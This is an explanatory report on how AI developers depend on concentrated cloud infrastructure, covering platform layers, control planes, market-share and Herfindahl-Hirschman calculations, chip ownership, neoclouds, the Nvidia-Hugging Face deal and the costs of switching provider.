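# Centralised cloud infrastructure and access to AI development capacity

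## What is a machine-learning platform made of?

A machine-learning platform is the storage, computing power and software services used to build, train and run machine-learning models. An organisation can assemble one from its own machines, but many AI developers rent most of it from a cloud operator, a firm that sells the use of its computers over a network. A few operators, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, hold much of the market. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power ("compute"), so these operators have some say over who gets to develop AI. Some governments want them to monitor large-scale computing or refuse certain customers. How much an operator can see or refuse depends on which parts of the platform it controls, and those parts may be in different places and have different owners.

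The usual definition of the cloud comes from *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, which Mell and Grance (2011) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under this definition, customers draw on a shared pool of servers, storage and networks on demand, with almost no contact with the provider's staff. Mell and Grance separate the physical layer, which is the hardware, from the abstraction layer, which is the software that runs across the hardware and lets customers order capacity in any quantity. Customers deal only with the abstraction layer. They can often choose a country or a data centre, but they generally do not know exactly where the machine doing their work is.

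### Chips, clusters and regions

The most important hardware for AI is the accelerator, a chip designed for the parallel arithmetic of machine learning. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. A server holds several accelerators, often eight, and very fast connections join many servers into a cluster that can work on a single task. The data centre is the building that houses the clusters, with its power supply, cooling, network lines and guards. Pilz and Heim (2023) estimated in *Compute at Scale* that a typical new data centre had a capacity of about 20 megawatts, enough for some 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though companies have since built far larger data centres.

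A cloud operator groups data centres in one area into a region, which it offers to customers as one location. Each AWS region has several "availability zones", physically separate sites with fast links between them, so that a power cut at one need not stop the others.

Distance matters because an accelerator sits idle until its data arrive. In *The Smol Training Playbook*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open AI models, reports how fast data moved on servers it rents from AWS. The speed was about 3 terabytes a second inside a GPU, 786 gigabytes a second between GPUs in one server, 42 between servers, and roughly 1 from a shared file system. In a test on up to 16 servers, one overheating GPU slowed the exchange of results from 350 to 100 gigabytes a second because all the others had to wait for it. Developers therefore prefer to keep the machines used for a training run close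 together, although some now spread a run over several sites.

### From raw text to a running model

The Japanese language model Llama 3.3 Swallow is a convenient example because its developers have described most of the set-up. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer adjusts until the model predicts text well. The Institute of Science Tokyo and Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology took the 70 billion weights that Meta had published as Llama 3.3 and trained them further on AWS machines, mostly with Japanese text. *Training Llama 3.3 Swallow* (Fujii, 2025) describes how they did it. Fujii led the work, but AWS published the account and three AWS employees are co-authors, so it is better evidence for what the team used than for how well AWS's products worked for them.

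The data came mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team extracted Japanese text, used a classifier to select pages of educational value, and added Wikipedia, English text, mathematics and program code, for a total of about 314 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They stored the data in Amazon S3, an object storage service, which keeps files such as datasets and model weights and serves them over a network to any machine with permission to read them. The team decided what to collect, what to discard and who could access it, while AWS ran the disks and set the price.

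Object storage holds a lot of data but is slow, so the Swallow team copied its data beforehand to a faster shared file system, which AWS also manages. Hugging Face had more trouble with storage when it trained SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters. The 24 terabytes of training data, together with other teams' files, pushed its fast storage to the limit. The storage software began moving files out to S3 in the middle of the run, and training stalled while the files came back. The engineers instead put a full copy of the data on every server's local drives. A replacement server then needed three hours to download everything from S3, so they kept a spare with the data already loaded. Customers who rent bare machines control such choices but also have to do this work themselves.

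Next the developer needs accelerators, and this is the provider's first real chance to refuse. AWS sets quotas on how much each account may rent. Fujii notes that a training cluster of this kind often needs more than the default quota, in which case the customer has to apply for an increase. The team used 32 servers with eight H100s each for 16 days and 6 hours, or about 100,000 chip-hours. It decided which jobs ran and when, and Slurm, a widely used scheduling program, assigned them to servers. AWS chose which physical machines provided those servers.

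How many chips a developer needs is a matter of arithmetic. By the usual estimate, training a model of this type takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face calculated

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (11 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

The engineers put the peak speed of an H100 at 720 × 10¹² operations a second and expected to reach 30% of it. At that rate, each chip would perform about 5.2 × 10²⁰ operations in four weeks, so they needed 379 chips. They secured 384, and according to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* the training took 24 days. By the same rule, Swallow's additional training took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less than SmolLM3 required, even though Swallow is more than twenty times as large, because the Tokyo team used much less text.

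During training, the cluster reads a batch of text, computes how wrong the model's predictions are, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. A model with 70 billion parameters does not fit in the memory of one H100, so the team used Megatron-LM, an open program from Nvidia, to split both the data and the model across all 256 chips. The program regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so that the team loses hours of work rather than weeks if a server breaks. Swallow's checkpoints went first to the fast file system and then to S3. Hugging Face saved one every two hours. The customer has the most control at this stage. It chooses the code, the settings and when to stop, while AWS supplies the servers, the network between them and a ready-made system image with the necessary drivers. The team tracked the health of the chips with monitoring tools that AWS hosts and the progress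 of the model with Weights & Biases, a separate company, so at least two firms held records of the run.

A finished model is a set of files, and developers keep track of its versions in a model registry, a catalogue that numbers them and shows which ones a team has approved. Large customers can build this layer themselves. Atlassian, which makes office software, has described a platform on which more than 100 teams run about 120,000 machine-learning workflows a month. It includes a registry, rules on who may read which columns of data, and an internal service for deploying models. The Swallow team published its weights on Hugging Face's public site, under licence terms from Meta and Google. Anyone can download the files and run them on other machines, so the model is no longer tied to AWS.

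To put a model to work, a developer loads its weights on a server and gives it an endpoint, a network address where other programs send inputs and get answers. *I tried deploying Nemotron 9B-v2-Japanese to SageMaker Tokyo Region*, by the Japanese consultancy Classmethod, documents the steps for an Nvidia model with 9 billion parameters. An engineer downloads the weights from Hugging Face, uploads them to S3 and serves them from an endpoint on SageMaker, AWS's managed machine-learning service, over private connections. The customer decides which model the endpoint runs and who may call it, but AWS operates the servers and can shut them down.

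### Renting machines, tools or finished models

Mell and Grance sort cloud services into three classes by how much the customer controls, and the names of these classes are now standard terms. In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents machines. In platform as a service (PaaS), the customer rents managed tools. In software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses a finished application, which in AI usually means a finished model.

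| | The customer controls | The provider controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| IaaS | Operating system, software, stored data | Buildings, hardware, most of the network | Amazon EC2, Azure Virtual Machines, Google Compute Engine |
| PaaS | Its own code and some settings | The above, plus operating system and storage | Amazon SageMaker, Azure Machine Learning, Google's Vertex AI (its name at launch in 2021) |
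| SaaS | Inputs and a few settings | Everything else, including the model | Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI's models on Azure, Gemini on Google Cloud |

Real products often fall between categories. The Swallow team used SageMaker HyperPod, which sets up the cluster for customers but lets them choose the servers and run their own training code. AWS has since added an option that lets customers train a custom model without choosing a type of machine, as Morita (2025) describes in *Amazon SageMaker AI's serverless model customization feature has been announced*.

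Convenience explains much of this drift. Kubernetes is a free, open-source program that manages software across many servers by repeatedly comparing what is running with what the customer asked for and correcting the difference. Many organisations still pay a cloud operator for a managed version because Kubernetes is so hard to set up securely. In *Enabling Secure and Ephemeral AI Workloads in Data Mesh Environments*, Patel and Ng (2025) warn that these organisations may then find it difficult to leave. They are promoting their own alternative, but the industry surveys they cite support them on the difficulty.

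*Platform power in AI* (Luitse, 2024) takes a darker view of the same development. Luitse used archived product pages, blog posts and press releases to trace how AWS, Azure and Google Cloud each built up services at every level, from purpose-built chips to ready-made AI functions, between January 2017 and April 2021. Luitse argues that the operators were trying to set the conditions under which everyone else develops AI. That may well be true, but most of the material comes from the companies' own publicity, as Luitse acknowledges, and it documents their strategy better than its effect on developers.

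### Using a model is not the same as developing one

Customers usually reach a finished model through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands with which one program calls another. Each call runs inference, in which the model computes an answer without changing its weights. Training changes the weights and takes far more computation. It needs about 6 operations per parameter per token, against roughly 2 for inference, and it processes far more tokens than an answer contains. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens, and Swallow's training took nearly a billion times as many. Inference for millions of users adds up and also needs large data centres. This is one reason why Hugging Face trained a small model, which costs less to run, for longer than the cheapest training plan would suggest.

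An API therefore lets people use AI without giving them development capacity, meaning the compute, storage and tools to train a model or change one substantially. With only an API to an American model, the Tokyo researchers could have written prompts in Japanese and built products on the answers. But they could not have trained the model on 210 billion tokens of Japanese web text, and they would have had no weights to publish. The supplier could also have withdrawn the model at any time.

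There are intermediate cases. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, but the provider chooses which models and methods to offer. The Swallow team built on Meta's weights, and a group that can afford such a project may not be able to afford to train a comparable model from scratch. The developers of the Qwen3 models, at the Chinese company Alibaba, report using 36 trillion tokens, more than a hundred times as many as the Swallow team.

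Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose a similar boundary for regulation. They count a firm as a compute provider if it gives customers access to hardware and enough freedom to decide how to use it. This definition includes IaaS and some PaaS but excludes ready-made models. It also includes companies such as Meta that supply compute mostly to their own staff, because otherwise an AI company could avoid the rules by not calling itself a customer.

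### Chips, building, cloud and model may have different owners

Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that one company owned both the hardware and the building's infrastructure in about 60% of data centres. The other 40% were "colocation" sites, where a specialist such as Equinix provides power, cooling and security for other companies' machines. In both cases, the owner of the machines may use them or rent them out as a cloud service. Training a model at a colocation site can involve four separate firms, which own the chips, own the building, operate the cloud and develop the model. Google does all of this itself when it trains its own models on its own TPUs in its own data centres.

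The division of roles matters in practice because each party controls different things. The owner of a building can cut the electricity but can do little to tell one customer's job from another's. The owner of the chips can sell them or ship them elsewhere. A cloud operator can close an account within minutes. Only the developer chooses the training data and the purpose of the model. A law that binds only chip owners may therefore impose no duty on the operator, who deals with the customers.

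Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud operators. Heim and colleagues include Apple, Meta, ByteDance, Oracle, Alibaba and Tencent, but in discussions of cloud rental the term chiefly means AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that mainly rent out accelerators and offer fewer other services than hyperscalers do.

### One control plane, many sites

Cloud operators divide their software into a control plane and a data plane. The control plane creates, configures, schedules and bills resources. Launching a server and creating a storage bucket are both control-plane actions, while a running server's ordinary work belongs to the data plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* compares this division to a network router, whose data plane moves packets according to rules that the control plane distributes.

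The most important service for questions of access is identity and access management (IAM), which records who the users are and what each may do. AWS requires IAM's authorisation for every operation on its cloud. According to AWS's *Global services*, the IAM control plane for all the ordinary commercial regions is in one of them, us-east-1 in northern Virginia. Each region has its own IAM data plane, which AWS describes as essentially a read-only copy of the central settings, and which checks requests locally. When an administrator in Osaka withdraws a colleague's right to use servers in Frankfurt, the change is made to a record in Virginia and enforced by the copy in Frankfurt. Control over a platform can therefore be centralised even when its hardware is spread across many regions, so the location of the chips is not enough to establish who can switch them off.

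Like IAM, S3 depends on us-east-1. According to AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1*, customers cannot create or delete an S3 bucket in any of the ordinary regions without us-east-1, because AWS checks there that no two buckets share a name. When a fault occurred in us-east-1 in October 2025, the analyst firm theCUBE Research reported errors even in regions whose own hardware was working. It traced the trouble to the system that translates network names into addresses.

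A breakdown in Virginia, however, shows only part of the operator's power over a distant machine. Capital One, an American bank that uses AWS, explains in *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* that servers already running carry on when the control plane fails, because they do not need it from minute to minute. When the control plane is working, an operator can use it to stop those servers deliberately.

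AWS has also built in some limits on purpose. According to AWS's *Partitions*, the company divides its regions into groups with independent copies of IAM. The regions in China form one group and those reserved for US government work form another, so a customer's login for Virginia works in Tokyo but not in Beijing.

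## How concentrated is the infrastructure?

Press reports in spring 2026 gave AWS 28% of the world's cloud market, Microsoft's Azure 21% and Google Cloud 14%. All three figures come from one market-research firm, Synergy Research Group, which Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026) names as its source. Synergy's original release, *Cloud Market Annual Revenue Run Rate Topped Half a Trillion Dollars* (2026), puts worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure at $128.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026. This includes IaaS, PaaS and "hosted private cloud", in which a provider runs machines for a single customer. Synergy estimated the total after most of the large providers had published their earnings for the quarter.

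If private cloud is left out, the combined share of the three companies rises from 63% to 67%. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026), which also uses Synergy data, reported a combined 67% for the second quarter. This is more likely to be the figure for public cloud alone than a gain of four points in three months. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows slower growth, from 61% in the third quarter of 2023 to 62% a year later and 63% in 2025. AWS lost some share over that time, while Microsoft and Google together gained more than it lost.

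Revenue is a reasonable measure of power over cloud customers in general, but a weaker measure of power over AI development. This is because a bank's payroll database counts as much as a training run that costs the same, and the chips that Google and Meta use for their own models bring in no cloud revenue.

### One index, several markets

Competition authorities often summarise a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Because of the squaring, one firm with 40% adds far more than four firms with 10% each. The three worldwide shares contribute

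28² + 21² + 14² = 784 + 441 + 196 = 1,421.

Other providers hold the remaining 37%. None is larger than Google, so they can add at most 473 points to the index, if two have 14% each and one has 9%. The actual figure must be much lower. Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports that CoreWeave entered the top ten at the end of 2025 with quarterly revenue of just over $1.5 billion, little more than 1% of the market. The worldwide index is therefore probably around 1,500. The leading three contributed 1,410 points in the third quarter of 2025, so the index has hardly changed. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800.

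The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent almost two years investigating the cloud market. It publishes market shares as ranges to protect companies' commercial secrets. Press accounts of its findings differ partly because it published two sets of figures for different areas. The CMA's *Summary of provisional decision* (2025), from January, gives 2023 shares for the UK. Its *Summary of final decision* (2025), from July, gives 2024 shares for the UK and the European Economic Area combined, according to a footnote. AWS has 40–50% of IaaS in the first document and 30–40% in the second, but because the areas differ, these figures do not show that its UK share fell.

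The table shows the same calculation for each of these markets. The index figures exclude firms without a published share, so the true values are somewhat higher.

| Market | Published shares | Contribution to the HHI |
|---|---|---|
| World, IaaS, PaaS and hosted private cloud, early 2026 | AWS 28%, Microsoft 21%, Google 14% | 1,421 |
| World, public cloud only, early 2026 | The three together 67% | About 1,600, if they divide it in the same proportions |
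| UK, IaaS, 2023 | AWS 40–50%, Microsoft 30–40% | 2,500–4,100 |
| UK, IaaS and PaaS together, 2023 | AWS 30–40%, Microsoft 30–40% | 1,800–3,200 |
| UK and EEA, IaaS, 2024 | Microsoft 30–40%, AWS 30–40%, Google 5–10% | 1,825–3,300 |
| UK and EEA, PaaS, 2024 | Microsoft 20–30%, AWS 10–20%, Google 5–10% | 525–1,400 |

British IaaS is highly concentrated even at the bottom of the CMA's ranges. Judging by the leading firms' shares, PaaS and the worldwide market fall below the US threshold for high concentration, although the same companies lead in all of them. The result depends on two choices, the first of which is the geographic area measured. A worldwide count includes the large Chinese clouds, which few British customers would consider, and averages across countries where different firms are strong.

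The second choice is which services to group together. Many more companies sell PaaS than IaaS, because a software firm can offer managed tools without building data centres. The CMA regards these firms as only a weak check on the IaaS providers, because they have to rent machines themselves. It also defines IaaS and PaaS as separate markets, so its *Appendix D*, on methods, warns against an index that covers both.

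According to the same appendix, the CMA calculated market shares using revenue figures from 11 providers and filled in the rest with estimates from two research firms, IDC and Synergy, so the British and worldwide figures are not fully independent. The providers also defined a British customer in different ways, mostly by billing address. The CMA calculated its own HHI, which it concedes is too high because it treated all the small providers as one firm. An "other" group with 40% of a market adds 1,600 points when counted as one firm, but only 40 if it consists of forty firms with 1% each. The error is larger for PaaS, where the "other" group is larger. The figures in the table, by contrast, are too low.

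AWS objected that the CMA had defined the market too narrowly, because customers can also run their own servers, and that concentration was falling even within the cloud. If customers' own servers were as large a market as the cloud, including them would halve each cloud provider's share and cut its contribution to the concentration index to a quarter of what it was.

The International Center for Law and Economics' *Response to provisional decision* argued that a high concentration index is only a starting point, since a firm may be large because its product is better. That is true, but the CMA did not rely on market shares alone. It found that AWS and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, and that fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year. It also found that some prices were rising and others were falling.

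A more serious problem for AI is that the CMA's IaaS shares are meant to cover ordinary servers, storage and networks, not accelerators, though a small amount of accelerator revenue got into the data. The shares are therefore a better guide to who stores a British company's data than to who could train its AI model. The CMA treats accelerator-based IaaS as a separate market because customers who need accelerators cannot use ordinary servers instead, or the reverse. It describes AWS, Microsoft and Google as strong suppliers of accelerated compute, without ranking them, and notes that the buyers are few and mostly AI developers.

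### Who owns the chips?

The best public data on accelerators come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Its figures for early 2026 were not final at the time. The estimates cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, and convert each type into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s based on its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Two chips with the same rating may still perform differently, for instance if one has too little memory for a particular model.

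The companies rank differently in AI compute than in cloud revenue. Google, third by cloud revenue, owns the most AI compute, with about 25% of everything sold since 2022 according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. About three quarters of Google's compute comes from its own TPUs, while the other hyperscalers depend mainly on Nvidia. Meta is also among the four largest owners, although it barely appears in the cloud statistics. If the other 46% is divided equally among the remaining four companies, the five together contribute about 1,150 to the HHI, the lowest value these figures allow. By this index, chip ownership is not clearly more concentrated than cloud revenue. But much of this compute, including Meta's, is not for rent, so a start-up that AWS turns away cannot use it instead.

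Epoch AI compiles its estimates from company statements, financial reports and analysts' research, and figures such as 71% are less certain than they look. Epoch's earlier summary put the five companies' share at about two thirds, up from roughly 60%. The revision is half as large as the increase Epoch now reports, though the share rises in both versions. Epoch also has no full breakdown of a sizeable group of "other" owners.

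Owning a chip is also different from using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, is the only such developer that Epoch tracks as an owner in its own right. In September 2026, Epoch began to estimate chip use, separately from ownership, for OpenAI and four other leading developers (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). A chip that Microsoft owns and OpenAI uses counts as Microsoft's in the ownership figures and as OpenAI's in the usage figures.

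### Who runs the largest clusters?

A company could own millions of accelerators in small groups and still be unable to train the largest models. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025) therefore counted whole systems. They searched public sources for clusters of AI chips and included those with at least 1% of the performance of the largest cluster known at the time. They found 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and, where possible, recorded or estimated each one's owner, performance, cost and power requirement.

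The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, and their cost and power needs doubled every year. In March 2025 the largest was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and hardware worth about $7 billion. It needed 300 megawatts of power, fifteen times the capacity of the typical new data centre that Pilz and Heim described in 2023. At the same rate of growth, a leading system in September 2026 would have about four times the performance Colossus had in March 2025. Companies' share of the total performance in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and most of the corresponding fall was in the share held by governments and universities.

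The newcomer xAI had a larger cluster than any hyperscaler. But a ranking by largest cluster can change with one new building, and it leaves out everything else a company owns. Google, for example, may spread as much computing capacity over several sites as xAI put in one. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, because companies seldom announce every cluster and Chinese owners have become more secretive. The growth rates are likely to be more reliable than the shares of particular owners.

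The rising cost of leading systems matters more for concentration than which system ranks first. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if the trend continues, the leading system in 2030 will need about two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power. They present this as an extrapolation, and a shortage of electricity or money could stop the trend. But very few companies could pay without help even for a system that cost as much as Colossus did in 2025.

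### Are neoclouds and laboratories ending the concentration?

By early 2026, Synergy counted five neoclouds among the thirty largest cloud providers. CoreWeave had grown from almost nothing to reach the top ten in about two years. FastForward's *Microsoft, Google chip away at Amazon’s cloud dominance as neoclouds rise*, from a venture-capital investor's newsletter, cites a Synergy estimate that neoclouds together earned more than $5 billion in the second quarter of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier.

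Neoclouds still had only 5% of the whole cloud market in the first quarter of 2026, or about $6.4 billion. That is surprisingly little growth since the previous spring for companies expanding so fast, so the two Synergy figures probably do not count quite the same revenue. Synergy adds that neoclouds have a substantially larger share of AI services, which is plausible because they sell little else, but it does not give the figure.

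Epoch's chip data are a better test. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave bought many chips while tripling their revenue, but the five largest owners of AI compute still increased their share of the world total.

The neoclouds also depend on the companies they are supposed to challenge. CoreWeave's share prospectus of March 2025 reported that Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. Nvidia was a supplier, customer and shareholder of CoreWeave. CoreWeave had paid for much of its hardware by borrowing from lenders led by the investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar, with the chips as security. Lenders want long contracts with customers who are certain to pay, which favours selling most of the capacity in advance to a few very large companies.

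CoreWeave has since signed large contracts with OpenAI and Meta, so it relies less on Microsoft but almost as much as before on big buyers. When Microsoft rents CoreWeave's servers, ownership statistics count the chips as CoreWeave's, even though Microsoft decides who may use them. Epoch's 71% therefore probably understates the share of compute that the five companies control.

AI laboratories do not always own the data centres described as theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic depended almost entirely on hyperscalers for compute when Epoch published its first ownership figures. Microsoft is also a large shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. The Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, is often called OpenAI's, but Crusoe developed the site, Oracle runs the cloud there and OpenAI rents the computing power. Oracle is one of Epoch's five largest owners, so this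 project adds to the share held by those five.

Revenue statistics can obscure this. Synergy lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the fastest-growing cloud *providers*, presumably because it counts their sales of model access to businesses as a platform service. A customer who pays OpenAI for model access then appears to be buying from a competitor of Microsoft, although some of that money may go to Microsoft to pay for the servers.

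That leaves xAI as the clearest exception. It bought its own chips and built the largest known cluster without needing a hyperscaler's permission. Its success is evidence that a company with billions of dollars to spend can enter the market, but much weaker evidence that a typical AI developer has gained another place to rent computing capacity. Neoclouds with spare capacity do offer such developers a real alternative, but many customers still stay with a hyperscaler because of lock-in as well as limited supply.

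### Where do models and datasets reside?

Machine learning needs data as well as chips, but nobody publishes market shares for storing that data. Most companies keep their private training data in object storage that they own or rent from a cloud operator. The closest proxy for the rented part is IaaS market share, which includes storage and much else. Public models and datasets are easier to find because so many are on Hugging Face. The site held more than 3 million models and roughly 500,000 datasets in September 2026, and had more than 18 million users, according to International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face*, which relays figures from Nvidia and the news site TechCrunch.

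Those numbers cannot be turned into a market share because there is no total to divide them by, and many of the models are small variations on a few popular ones. The numbers do show that authorship is far more dispersed than hosting. Nvidia, the site's largest single contributor of open models and data, has published more than 500 models and 250 datasets there, yet 500 models are less than 0.02% of the collection.

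Nvidia signed an agreement on 2 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $11.9 billion, plus up to $1 billion to retain employees. Hugging Face remains a separate company for now because the purchase needs regulators' approval. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

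The deal has little effect on the shares discussed so far, because Hugging Face does not own many chips. But it links two parts of the supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* argues that the deal would also give it a much larger role in how open models reach developers. The obvious fear is that the site would begin to favour software written for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has promised in a filing with the US securities regulator that users can still upload and download what they like, and that the site will continue to support other makers' hardware. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also said that nobody will need Nvidia chips to use the site.

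Lilly (2026) recalls in *It's Official* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has called concentrated power the biggest risk in AI, and that he turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep its promise, since developers would find a site that shut out other chips less useful and would have a reason to leave. A subtler preference, such as testing new features first on Nvidia hardware, would be harder to detect and might not break the promise.

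Control over a model hub is also weaker than control over accelerators. If Hugging Face deleted the Swallow weights, downloaded copies would survive, but an accelerator can serve only so many users at once and its owner can withdraw access. The hub has more influence over what developers find first and which formats and tools they learn to expect.

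## Why do developers stay with a few large providers?

The CMA found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider in a year. Customers may stay because they are satisfied, or because leaving is too expensive or difficult. The switching rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but examining what a developer would have to pay, rebuild or give up to leave can help distinguish them.

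### Data centres, chips and a place in the queue

A customer can leave a provider only if another has enough capacity. Data centres cost so much that few companies can offer capacity on the scale of a hyperscaler. In mid-2024 Microsoft's capital spending reached $19 billion in one quarter, nearly all of it for cloud computing and AI, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $13 billion in a quarter. These figures come from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission. Both companies have since raised their spending. A new provider has to raise a sizeable fraction of such sums before its first customer pays anything. CoreWeave did this largely by borrowing.

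Even developers who can pay cannot always get chips. In 2023 developers reported waiting months for accelerators at the major clouds, and one told reporters that AI servers were unavailable without an existing contract or payment in advance. FTC staff also quote internal documents from the providers, without naming the companies. One provider complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs and hoarding them. In 2023 a provider admitted that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups because they needed GPUs in short bursts and could not commit to long contracts.

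This is good evidence that large, committed customers got priority for rented chips, but it does not support the common suspicion that Nvidia supplied the hyperscalers before other buyers. The evidence dates from a severe shortage, and FTC staff did not know whether the start-ups' position had since improved. Still, a developer that expects another shortage has a reason to keep its contract even when it does not need all the capacity.

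Amazon, Google and Microsoft also design their own accelerators, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia. They do not sell these chips, so a developer that wants to use Amazon's Trainium has to rent it from AWS.

### Discounts, credits and habits

Customers who commit to a provider in advance pay less. AWS offers lower prices to those who commit to spending a fixed amount per hour for one or three years. Google advertises discounts of about 56% on some GPU servers for a three-year commitment, according to the FTC. At that discount, three years cost about as much as 16 months at the full price, so a customer who expects to need the server for longer than that has good reason to commit. But the customer then owes the remaining payments whether or not it uses the server, so switching to a competitor a year later would mean paying both providers.

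Young companies often begin with free cloud credits. *Big AI* (van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari, 2024) describes programmes at all three hyperscalers that give AI start-ups credits, technical advice and training. By the time the credits run out, a start-up's code probably relies on the provider's storage, permissions and job commands. The paper describes this as a source of lock-in, which is plausible, but does not measure how many start-ups stay afterwards or how many would have chosen the same provider anyway.

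Staff training also encourages developers to stay with one provider. Amazon offers courses and certificates for its own cloud, AWS, and once offered a musical keyboard to help developers learn about machine learning. An engineer who knows AWS well is worth more to an employer that uses it. A team that changes provider loses some speed and confidence, but much of its knowledge carries over to other clouds.

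Proprietary interfaces are harder to leave. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software platform that works only on Nvidia hardware, and Amazon's chips through Neuron, which works only on Amazon's. Every large cloud rents out Nvidia chips, so CUDA code can move between them with modest changes, but code written for Neuron has to stay on AWS or be rewritten. The Swallow team could have taken Megatron-LM and Slurm to another provider, but it would have had to replace its HyperPod set-up and the access rules on its S3 storage.

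### What would it cost to move a petabyte?

Suppose that a developer keeps one petabyte of data, or a million gigabytes, in S3 in Virginia and wants to move to another provider. AWS charges an egress fee for sending data out to the internet. Cloudflare's *What is AWS data transfer pricing?*, from a network company that competes with AWS, gives the public prices in slightly rounded form. They come to $90 per terabyte for the first 50 terabytes in a month, $70 for the next 100 and $50 for anything above that. The fee for the whole petabyte would be

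(50 × $90) + (100 × $70) + (850 × $50) = $54,000.

This is probably the most the developer would pay. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*, customers who transfer more than 500 terabytes a month should contact the company, which usually means they can negotiate. AWS also waives the fee for eligible customers who move all their data off its cloud, or off one of its services, and offers reduced rates for some uses in the EU.

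The transfer also takes time. A petabyte is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so a 10-gigabit-per-second link needs 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days, at full speed. In practice it would take longer, perhaps two weeks. The developer can keep working during the transfer but pays for storage at both ends for a while.

There is no list price for rewriting the pipelines, the programs that prepare data and start training jobs, so any figure is an assumption. If four engineers need six months and each costs $20,000 a month, the work costs $480,000, almost nine times the egress fee. At the same salaries, the $54,000 fee would pay for 2.7 months of one engineer's time, so rewriting costs more than the fee for any team that needs longer than that. A team whose software is already portable might need less time, but Atlassian, with its more than 100 teams, would surely need far more.

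For many language-model developers, the egress fee matters even less than this example suggests. Moving the 24 terabytes of training data for SmolLM3 would cost about $2,200 at list prices and take five or six hours. A petabyte is more typical of a company that works with video or medical images.

Egress fees matter more to a developer that wants to use two clouds at once. An example in AWS's *Amazon VPC* shows that moving data between AWS servers and S3 in the same region is free. AWS does charge for sending the data to a server outside AWS. If the developer leaves its petabyte in S3 and rents cheaper accelerators elsewhere, each complete reading of the data costs up to $54,000. Reading it once a month for a year costs up to $648,000, and the waiver does not apply because the customer is not leaving. The developer can avoid most of this by keeping a second copy next to the new accelerators,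 but then it pays for storage twice and has to send over every change. Engineers call this pull of large datasets on computing work "data gravity", and free transfer into AWS strengthens it. Cloudflare has mocked the combination of free inbound and paid outbound transfer as "Hotel California" pricing, and points out that wholesale network capacity normally costs the same in both directions.

### What can product catalogues show about lock-in?

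Two academic studies examine how the hyperscalers built services that are difficult to leave. Both use technography, a close reading of a company's public technical documents to work out how its systems fit together and whom they benefit. Luitse first dated each AI service from archived product pages, then read the companies' publicity closely to see how they explained what they were doing.

Luitse identifies three strategies. In vertical integration, a company connects its own products from the chip upwards. Amazon's AI chips, for example, were available only through its Neuron software or through SageMaker, which by 2021 had more than 20 components, from data labelling to monitoring finished models. In complementary innovation, a company takes the same technology into new industries, as when Amazon turned equipment-monitoring tools from its warehouses into a service for other companies'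 factories. In abstraction, a company hides technical complexity behind simple commands. Microsoft's Machine Learning Designer let customers build a model by dragging blocks around a screen instead of writing code, but the same design locked them in, because they then had to run the model on Azure's version of Kubernetes.

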